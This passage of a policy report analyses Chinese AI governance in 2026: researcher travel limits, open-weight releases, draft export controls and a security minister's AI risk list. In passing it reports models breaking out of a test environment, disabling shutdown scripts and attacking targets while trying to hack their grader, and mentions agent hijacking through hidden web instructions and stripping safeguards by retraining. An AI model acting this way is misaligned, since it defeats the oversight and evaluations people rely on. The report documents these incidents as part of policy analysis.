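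There are no public figures showing that this has happened. One small piece of evidence against it is Xiao's statement that Manus received more than a thousand CVs within a day of its September launch. But applicants to one popular start-up are a poor guide to the choices of the few hundred or so people whom officials might most want to keep, and Xiao had a business reason to advertise the number.

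### What this does to safety research

A list based on strategic importance is likely to include some of the people foreign safety researchers most need to meet. The engineers who train a frontier model often also study its failures and know things that don't appear in papers, such as which attempted fixes failed. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, makes a similar point about AI talent in general, that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning knowledge that isn't written down.

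If a workshop in London invited a DeepSeek engineer to explain how the company's models learned to cheat on tests, an official would have to decide whether the talk might reveal training methods. Developers everywhere would share the benefit of approving the trip, but the official could take the blame for a leak. Refusing would usually be safer for the official, even one who thought the research was valuable.

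Even with travel approval, the engineer could still break export rules. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even oral communications could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. A careless answer at the workshop might therefore violate those rules and give officials grounds for an exit ban. Speaking by video would avoid the need for travel approval but not this risk. The Counter-Espionage Law adds to the uncertainty about what the engineer can share.

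No public report describes a Chinese researcher missing a safety conference because officials refused approval, or organisers moving a safety meeting for that reason. Chinese researchers and companies were prominent at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, in San Diego in December 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The advice to avoid the United States was nine months old by then and had not stopped everyone from going.

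Evidence from after May 2026 is thinner. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October and briefed its technical staff. The visit shows that Chinese safety specialists can still meet American developers in person. But Concordia AI doesn't build frontier models, so the travel approval requirement is probably not aimed at its staff. A similar visit by DeepSeek's engineers would be much better evidence that safety exchanges had continued.

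Some contact has shrunk for reasons other than travel approval. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that in July 2026 Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. Nobody needed permission to leave China for those meetings, so the refusal suggests a wider caution about American contacts.

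NeurIPS also lost some Chinese participants in 2026 because of a dispute over American sanctions. In March, its organisers published a rule that excluded papers from sanctioned institutions. Within four days, the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding scholars' attendance, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). NeurIPS apologised and corrected the rule, which had gone further than American law required. But a Chinese scientist told The Wire China (2026) that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. It will therefore be hard to tell whether travel approval caused any fall in Chinese attendance in 2026.

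The lack of known refusals is also weak evidence that safety researchers can travel freely. Someone who was refused permission would have little reason to say so publicly, and an engineer who expected a refusal might decline the invitation and give the foreign organisers a different reason.

Holding more meetings in China would avoid the approval requirement, and Shanghai already hosts safety events with foreign guests each summer. The September regulation adds a small burden to such meetings too. Under Article 3, a Chinese institution that writes an invitation letter for a foreign visitor is responsible for the letter's accuracy and must help the immigration authorities check it.

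## Open-weight models: Xi's support and the proposed limits on foreign access

Chinese AI engineers may need permission to travel, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone in the world to download, run or alter for free. In July 2026, officials appeared to question this practice, and ten days later Xi Jinping appeared to endorse it.

### Two signals in July

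On 7 July, Reuters reported that officials had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the past month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings and NDRC officials attended, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two of the three unnamed sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Two also said any limits might apply only to future models. One source said officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The ministry, the NDRC and the companies did not comment.

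Two sources said the authorities feared that Washington would use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, against China. That fear is a reason to limit foreign access to Chinese models only if officials expect a Chinese company to build something similar soon. Estimates at the time put that as little as four months away, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

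At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version of the speech). Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* described open-source AI itself as the opportunity. In the official text, the opportunity is the spread of AI "from the digital world into the physical world", and open source is one way to use it.

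Xi's Chinese phrase, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), also predates ChatGPT and applies to more than AI models. The Strategist traces it to the 2017 national AI plan and notes that Xinhua used it in March 2026 for the design of AI chips. The phrase does not commit China to publishing the weights of every frontier model.

In the second of his four main points, on risk, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's phrase for other states restricting trade and technology on security grounds. Near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks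 specific to AI. She was not sure that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about models' goals.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, thinks the speech left the matter open. He argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation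 body* (2026) reported.

WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no power to test models or limit their release. Xi's promises to developing countries were mostly about using AI: 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She said China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had not been very successful, and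 she wanted to see a broader range of members before judging this one.

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago. The bank offers its members loans, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. The comparison is weakened by the fact that countries can download Chinese models without joining WAICO. Membership would be worth more if China restricted those downloads and exempted members.

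### What China gains from open weights

Open weights have brought Chinese companies many users. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Singapore's national AI programme based one of its models on Qwen. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that foreign developers who adapt and test these models also do free research for the companies that made them.

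Chinese scholars hope that exporting models will also spread Chinese standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance rules that come with them. Zhang considers this more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. A company that publishes its weights doesn't have to serve every user from its own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adjust their products to run the model well. Li Zixuan of Z.ai gave trust as another commercial reason for openness. He said American customers "just don't accept" a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai has to be open to enter the American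 market.

Cheung and Wang add that having the weights benefits security, because China's government, banks and armed forces can run a model offline on classified data and no foreign supplier can cut them off. This is a good argument for having the weights but a weaker one for publishing them, since Alibaba could give a ministry a private copy.

### What China gives away

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Users can modify them, and neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the copies end up. Gu Lingyun, a Chinese scholar, raised this problem in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that companies would be barred from publishing, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

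In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The hackers may not have needed open weights, because DeepSeek also offers its models online. But open weights make misuse harder to stop, because a company can close an abusive customer's account but can't cut off access to a downloaded copy.

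An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for foreign governments but weaker for criminal groups, which may be able to rent the computing power they need. The engineer also works for a company that benefits from open release.

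Webster offers several reasons why Beijing has not stepped in. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, because China's internet controls would expose anyone who tried to reach large numbers of people. He takes cyberattacks and biological weapons more seriously as possible triggers for a ban. Chinese models are also roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react. Relying on that delay becomes riskier as the gap closes.

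### What outsiders can learn, and undo

A model's weights are much more useful to safety researchers than online access. With the weights, researchers can examine the calculations inside the model, train a copy further and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. Online access only lets them send questions and read answers, and the company may change the model at any time. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that even when companies release weights, they seldom publish the training data and code, so outsiders usually cannot check what a model learned from.

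The same access lets users remove safeguards, as Framework 3.0 acknowledges. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and the results of that training are stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on examples in which it complies. The filters a company runs around its online service offer no protection once the model is on someone else's computer.

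The most detailed recent government test of a Chinese open-weight model covers Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and within a day had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

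K3 did much worse on the hardest part. In 41 of the tasks, the flaw was in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and full success meant running any code on the target. K3 never managed this, while the most capable comparison models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* concludes that K3 set a new record for open-weight models but was well behind the leading American models.

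K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, but the public versions have them. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Ding and Anderson reported that K3 also broke out of a test environment at the British institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

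Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot published the weights afterwards, which should let evaluators run the remaining tests on their own machines. The evaluation also did not measure how much more dangerous K3 could become with further training, though at least for cyberattacks, it had few safeguards for a criminal to remove.

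### What Beijing proposed in October

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry and MOST, the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm.

The bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on the state's most sensitive category of data, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they meet certain technical thresholds.

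The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applied these conditions to existing models. No Chinese model was known to have met the first, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing required. Four met the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is vague because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. Under it, a model might also need an export licence because it did well on a safety test. Bloomberg treated the use of "important data" in training as an extra requirement, but the law firm's reading supports ChinaTalk's.

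The draft is milder than the July report suggested, because how it treats a model depends mostly on how the model leaves China. The table is based on the commerce ministry's published answers about the draft.

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or online service | No export control |
| Already public through open release or academic papers | No export control |
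| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a foreign customer's own systems | Export licence if the model is restricted |
| Shared within WAICO for training, technology sharing or rule-making | Further "convenience and support" |

A company would therefore need a full licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Germany, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide. This makes more sense if Beijing wants to gain influence through open models while controlling private sales of Chinese technology than if it wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The WAICO exception gives members a practical benefit they did not have in July.

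The ministry said its aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber tools mainly about state security. The two motives are hard to separate because Xi has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security.

Beijing also has to explain why these controls are not the "overstretching" that Xi condemned. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that every country may control technology exports and that others have abused this right. The ministry said it had followed international practice. That is partly true of the computing threshold, which matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

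For joint safety research, the draft makes publishing easier than private sharing. A laboratory in Shanghai that wanted to lend a British partner an unpublished tool for finding software flaws would need a licence if the tool met the draft's thresholds. If the laboratory published a paper about the method, the controls would not cover the published knowledge. Joint research that uses foreign resources could also get an automatic licence, though Akin noted in November that the ministry had not released all the details.

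Most of this is not yet law. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the list a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer or license any of the 40 technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that included such a step and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license. The harsher penalties for theft that Reuters reported in July are not known to have become law.

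### What the companies release now

In July, Webster wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that two signs would suggest Beijing was limiting open models: companies no longer publishing their best models, and open models with limits that the government had required. By November, developments resembling both signs had appeared, but the government's role was unclear.

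Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson. It had earlier kept the top versions of Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 closed, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba sells cloud computing and earns more when customers have to use its own service, and Webster thought this was the most likely reason for the earlier closed release. Chinese media also reported a dispute inside the company in January, between engineers who favoured publishing weights and managers who were more concerned about revenue. The newest closed model could be a response to the October draft, a business decision or both. ByteDance also keeps its main Doubao models closed.

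Other developers made their models less useful for attacks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing attack material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not a complete solution.

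These changes address part of the problem that the Kimi K3 test exposed, but a model that writes ordinary programs well still has much of the skill needed to write malware. The changes also hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills to find flaws before criminals do. Ding and Anderson reported that the recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had improved defensive abilities, so the developers were at least trying to separate defensive skills from offensive ones.

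Open releases have also continued under the new registration rule. On 22 October the state broadcaster said through its account Yuyuan Tantian that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly. Still, two well-known developers got through the process within a week, which would be surprising if officials intended registration as a hidden ban.

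Only some leading Chinese companies still publish their best models, and Beijing seems willing to accept this. In a statement, the chair of the July conference encouraged open source but asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices", according to The Strategist.

### Rival agencies or one policy?

Rivalry between agencies with different aims can explain only part of the mixed signals. The commerce ministry controls exports and led the private meetings, while Xi's speech was partly diplomacy aimed at developing countries. But the commerce ministry and the NDRC both evidently want openness and control at once. The NDRC took part in the meetings and, on the day of the speech, published an eight-point plan for sharing AI with developing countries. The commerce ministry's draft contains both bans and automatic licences for open-source releases.

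Another explanation is that China has a single policy of opening older models and guarding the newest. Some Chinese experts have proposed something close to this. At the court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels: a simple filing for basic open-source technology; security reviews and export controls for frontier technology; and little or no open release for technology that affects national security. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards such a system. In the *People's Daily*, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had already described open and closed models as "two legs" that the industry needs.

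The releases since July and the October draft suggest that Beijing sorts models by what they can do and how they leave the country, rather than by age. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest and strongest model, and Beijing let the company publish it ten days after Xi's speech. Under the draft, even the largest models could get an automatic licence. The draft is strictest about particular dangers, such as malicious code, and about private transfers of technology and ownership. The policy may still have begun as a compromise between agencies, since the draft came three months after the meetings and nobody outside has seen the earlier versions.

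Such a policy needs good tests of how dangerous a model is. Computing power, size and rankings show how strong a model is, but a smaller model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a larger general one. The Wire China warns that officials without reliable measures of dangerous abilities will misjudge some models, and that an open model cleared under a poorly set threshold will spread worldwide. China still has no evaluator with clear authority to judge these risks, so the draft could increase demand for safety research even as it makes some of that research harder to share.

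Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that Beijing cannot avoid the problem of dangerous models forever. The October draft would be hard to apply to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. Its developer could apply for an automatic licence to publish it as open source, and officials could reply that the model falls under the ban on malicious-code technology. The ministry's explanation of the draft so far does not make clear which rule would take precedence.

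## The state security minister's list of AI risks, September 2026

In an article published on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos model. The article sets out six risks from AI and seven remedies. It expresses part of the fear that Reuters' unnamed sources had described in July, that Washington would use Mythos against China.

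### Who Chen is and how much the article counts

Chen is both minister and party secretary of the MSS, according to Caixin, which reprinted the article's opening. The ministry is responsible for political security as well as intelligence. It reports to the party's top body for legal and political affairs, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) calls the article the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

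Chen's article places no duties on anyone. He presents it as an application of Xi Jinping's instructions and starts with eight points drawn from Xi's statements. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, one of these points makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Chen was therefore not free to argue that development should give way to safety, even if he believed it. He could still tell other officials which dangers his ministry takes most seriously, and he did so in the regulator's own magazine.

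The article went online the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, but Chen does not mention that call. He had most likely finished the article weeks before, because its figures on AI use stop at June and, according to the Hong Kong news service ET Net, it also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. Bloomberg saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

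### Rumours, hacking and leaks

Chen puts political security at the top. In the Chinese text of the six risks, which the financial site JRJ published on 14 September, he accuses "hostile forces" of using fake video and audio, AI-written posts and automated commenters to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He gives no actual case, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a hypothetical one to Infobae, in which a fake video of Xi making an announcement spreads before anyone can correct it.

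In Chen's view, the scale of AI use in China makes this worse. More than 500 million people there had used AI products by June, and the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. The state already acts against this risk. According to a commentary in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, the CAC reported in September that its campaign against AI-made falsehoods and impersonation had removed more than 5.6 million items and penalised some 49,000 accounts. Those totals cover ordinary fraud and fakery as well as anything foreign.

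Chen is much more specific about the next risk, cyberattack. He says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new phase in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale and AI is used to fight AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find large numbers of weaknesses, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks automatically.

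The ability to link flaws matters most. Someone attacking a power company might need one flaw to get into its email, another to gain an administrator's rights and a third to reach the machines that control the grid. If a model can find all three and work out the order to use them in, the attacker needs much less skill and money. Chen says this puts China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Martin points out that Chen does not say anyone has used either model against China.

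Shortly before Chen's article appeared, a small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. If released, the worm could easily have taken over millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report. This is the team's own claim, but it supports Chen's point that the barriers have fallen, because the team was a few private programmers and not an intelligence service.

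Chen says foreign intelligence agencies use AI to spy by trawling the web, mining data and profiling people. He also blames leaks on Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products, which sends it abroad.

His last example of a leak is "lobster", the nickname of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became hugely popular in the first half of 2026. People install it on their own computers and allow it to read files, send messages and run programs. Chen lists two structural problems with such tools: outsiders can take remote control of the device, and private information can leak out. Both arise because an agent needs wide permissions to be useful, and anyone who hijacks it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, gets the same permissions.

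Chen's complaint about foreign AI products could affect safety researchers, though he doesn't mention them. Evaluators often use a strong model to mark another model's answers because there are too many for people to read. A Chinese laboratory that sent its model's answers about explosives or malware to Claude for marking would be doing roughly what Chen warns against.

### Monopoly, social strain and war

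Technological monopoly is the risk that bears most directly on competition with the United States. Chen doesn't name the country, but he says states that lead in AI theory, model design and computing power are holding others back in the name of national security. He says they do this through entity lists, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. Bloomberg compared this to Xi's July complaint about overstretching national security.

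Chen's "entity lists" are trade blacklists like the American one that includes BAAI. His objection to closed-source ecosystems is more interesting for safety research, because American developers often defend closed models on safety grounds, while Chen treats closure as a way to dominate. A Chinese researcher who argued for keeping a dangerous model's weights private would have to explain how that differed from the closure Chen objects to.

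Chen's fifth risk, to what he calls the social governance system, is the closest to the usual subjects of technical safety research. He writes that "black box" algorithms, whose reasons for an answer nobody can trace, and data "poisoning", in which someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data, can both amplify social bias. He adds that misuse of personal data may destroy users' trust, that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and that law and ethics keep falling behind the technology.

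A Chinese professor who studies how models reach their decisions could use this part of the list to justify the work on national security grounds.

Chen ends his list with war. He writes that the side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped to combine intelligence, advise commanders, identify targets, support combat and shape opinion. He says AI is moving from a supporting role to a "key role". He presents the danger as being on the weaker side, and does not warn here that a system could pick the wrong target or escalate a crisis beyond control.

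### What is missing from the six risks

Chen's six risks do not include people losing control of an AI system. The closest is the hijacked "lobster", but in that case a hostile person has taken over the agent. AFP, in a report carried by the Egyptian newspaper *Shorouk*, also noted that he did not address existential risks or any need to slow AI development.

Other parts of the Chinese state were also writing about loss of control over AI at the time. Two days after Xi's July speech, Xinhua published a commentary on preventing AI from running out of control and harming human welfare. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which includes cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts, came out in the same week as Chen's article, under the guidance of the agency whose magazine published the article.

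Chen most likely leaves out the risk of a model resisting shutdown because the MSS's job is to look for adversaries, and such a model has no foreign government behind it. Chen may also have left the subject to the CAC because the CAC was already handling it. But a national security framing can include this risk. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, whose February 2025 essay put existential risk on the national security agenda, also discussed the danger of building black-box AI into nuclear command, according to AI Safety in China. Chen covers the military use of AI but does not mention that danger.

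The list also omits biological weapons. This is more surprising, because the MSS had warned in January about foreigners collecting Chinese biological samples. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry wrote that people could use AI to design toxins or help a disease spread. They proposed a list of dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and harmful uses), along with registration and special training for the people and institutions that work on them. Such a rule would directly affect safety researchers, because testing whether a model can help with a pathogen requires some of the same knowledge.

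Chen's list of six risks also omits foreign research ties, such as foreign grants, joint laboratories, conferences and visiting scholars. The omission is significant because the ministry's January warning shows that it is willing to accuse foreign partners of using academic cooperation as cover. But it supports only limited conclusions, since Chen's paragraph on leaks is broad enough to cover a researcher who emails test data to a colleague in London, and the Counter-Espionage Law applies whether or not the minister mentions it.

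Chen also does not consider that a model from a Chinese company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek might itself cause a disaster. Apart from his general remarks on social governance, he locates the dangerous technology abroad or in tools that anyone can download. The risk from Chinese models is the most useful argument Chinese safety researchers have, since those are the models they can most easily test and the ones Beijing can regulate.

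### The seven remedies

The remedies are more general than the risks. Taiwan's *United Daily News* lists them in order, and Lianhe Zaobao and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) add details. None of these sources mentions a budget, so the table's last column is a judgement about where the remedies would lead if officials carried them out.

| Remedy | What Chen proposes | Probable effect on safety research |
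|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Party control of the internet and of data | Confines it |
| Joint work by departments | AI security built into other security work, with stronger security reviews | Confines it |
| Risk warning | A supervision platform, research on emerging risks, regular guides for companies and officials | Could fund it |
| Scientific innovation | Home-grown chips, development frameworks and software, with shared data and computing networks | Mostly neither |
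| Law | Specific rules for AI research, development, use and oversight | Probably confines it |
| Publicity | New ways to inform and mobilise the public | Neither |
| International cooperation | Fairer global rules, technical exchange, shared results | Neither, though it could ease contact |

Risk warning is the only one of Chen's remedies that clearly needs safety researchers. He wants a platform to monitor AI security, studies of the potential risks of new technologies, and guides that tell companies and government departments how to protect themselves. Whoever writes the guides must first find out what the newest models can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT already test models and could compete for the work.

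The platform's research would depend on which agency ran it, and the published accounts of Chen's plan don't name one. The CAC might focus mostly on fake videos and forbidden content, while the MSS might fund excellent research on automated hacking and keep nearly all of it secret. In that case, Chinese scientists would know more about the danger but publish less, which would hurt a field that relies on other people repeating its tests.

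The restrictive remedies work mainly through control of data. The principle that "the party manages data" doesn't set out a procedure, so a university that wants to publish a set of dangerous prompts, or the record of a successful attack, can't tell from it who may approve publication. If departments build AI security into all their other security work, as Chen asks, more of them will have a say in such decisions.

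Researchers might welcome a law on AI research that defined which test results they may share, because the present rules are unclear on this. Given the rest of the article, though, a law drafted with the MSS's advice seems more likely to add reviews than remove them.

Chen's chapter on innovation shows his order of priorities most clearly. He calls for research into AI's basic principles, which might include how models work internally, but the goals he names are computing chips, development frameworks and application software. He also wants faster work on shared pools of data and on the national network that sends computing tasks from eastern China to data centres in the west. AFP linked this to technological sovereignty. Safety researchers also need computing power, so they would benefit somewhat, but only after the companies building the models.

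On international cooperation, Chen says that China opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and wants to "promote technological exchanges and the open sharing of achievements" (China Daily's translation). This is the line in the article most favorable to open research, and a researcher applying to host a foreign colleague could quote it. But it is also a standard diplomatic phrase, and Chen's immediate complaint is about other countries' barriers. Five weeks later, the Chinese government proposed new AI export controls of its own.

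### What changed since April 2025

Chen had already written about AI in a long essay on national security, published on 15 April 2025 in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. The essay covered terrorism, espionage and Taiwan, and included one paragraph on technological change in which AI was the only technology he named. According to AI Safety in China, Chen wrote that AI was developing explosively and that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the balance of power and the way states govern, and he complained that advanced nations were blocking latecomers.

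Seventeen months later, Chen devoted a whole article to AI. In 2025 he had expressed a general worry about technological risk, but in 2026 he named two American models and a type of agent, and cited a war in which armies had used AI. He also proposed more than he had in 2025, when he asked for better risk assessment and prevention so that technology would be "safe, reliable and controllable". He now wanted a platform, regular guides and specific laws.

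The minister's view of the rivalry barely changed between the two essays. In the first, he described advanced nations blocking latecomers, and in the second he gave more detail about how the same nations do it, such as by drawing up entity lists.

The 2026 article also makes it less likely that Chen used "controllable" in the first essay to hint at a worry about losing control of AI. He still did not make loss of control one of his six risks, even though the 2026 article was much longer and other official documents had described models evading human control during the previous year. Sheehan reads the slogan as a call for Chinese control over the technology, which fits both essays better.

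### How outsiders read it

The text supports Bloomberg's view, published in The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, that political control and rivalry frame Chen's account of the risks. Chen describes four of the six risks as involving a foreign opponent, and a fifth, on war, concerns which side wins, so only the risk on social governance would exist without rivals.

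Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, went further, telling Infobae that the article drew a red line before AI talks with the United States and that Beijing would never trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. The first claim is hard to confirm if Chen finished writing in the summer. The second predicts what negotiators will do, and the MSS is only one of the bodies that instruct them, but it probably describes what Chen himself would advise.

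Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that Chinese policy concentrates on present harms to people and society. He said Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation, rather than as a "god-in-a-box". But he also said three things had pushed AI up the list of priorities: sudden jumps in ability, well-known incidents that served as "warning shots", and the worrying speed at which AI was automating its own development.

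Tse talks to Chinese policymakers and companies for a living, so his view deserves weight, though Concordia AI also benefits if safety is a rising priority. Xi's language supports his view. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change of tone in a speech to scientists on 8 July, in which Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". According to Trivium, Xi had gone from saying AI might go wrong to saying it was going wrong.

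Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, suggested to AFP why foreigners might miss such a change. He saw more similarities than differences between the two countries' worries about AI safety, but said that people in China don't fight over them in court or in public. He thought the government would rank the cybersecurity threat from AI agents acting without human oversight very high among its concerns.

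Chen's article confirms part of what Tse and Xu describe. AI's new hacking abilities clearly alarmed the minister, and he wanted the state to respond. His six risks do not include the automation of AI research, which Tse also mentioned. Scientists who study it will probably find TC260, whose Framework 3.0 warns about it, more receptive than the ministry, which can stop them from sharing their findings.

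## Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow AI development

In an essay published the day before Chen's article went online, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies to slow down and called for measures against China. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "threat narratives", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Both objected mainly to those measures and to the Western framing of China as a threat. Neither argued that frontier AI should advance as fast as possible.

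### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

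His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

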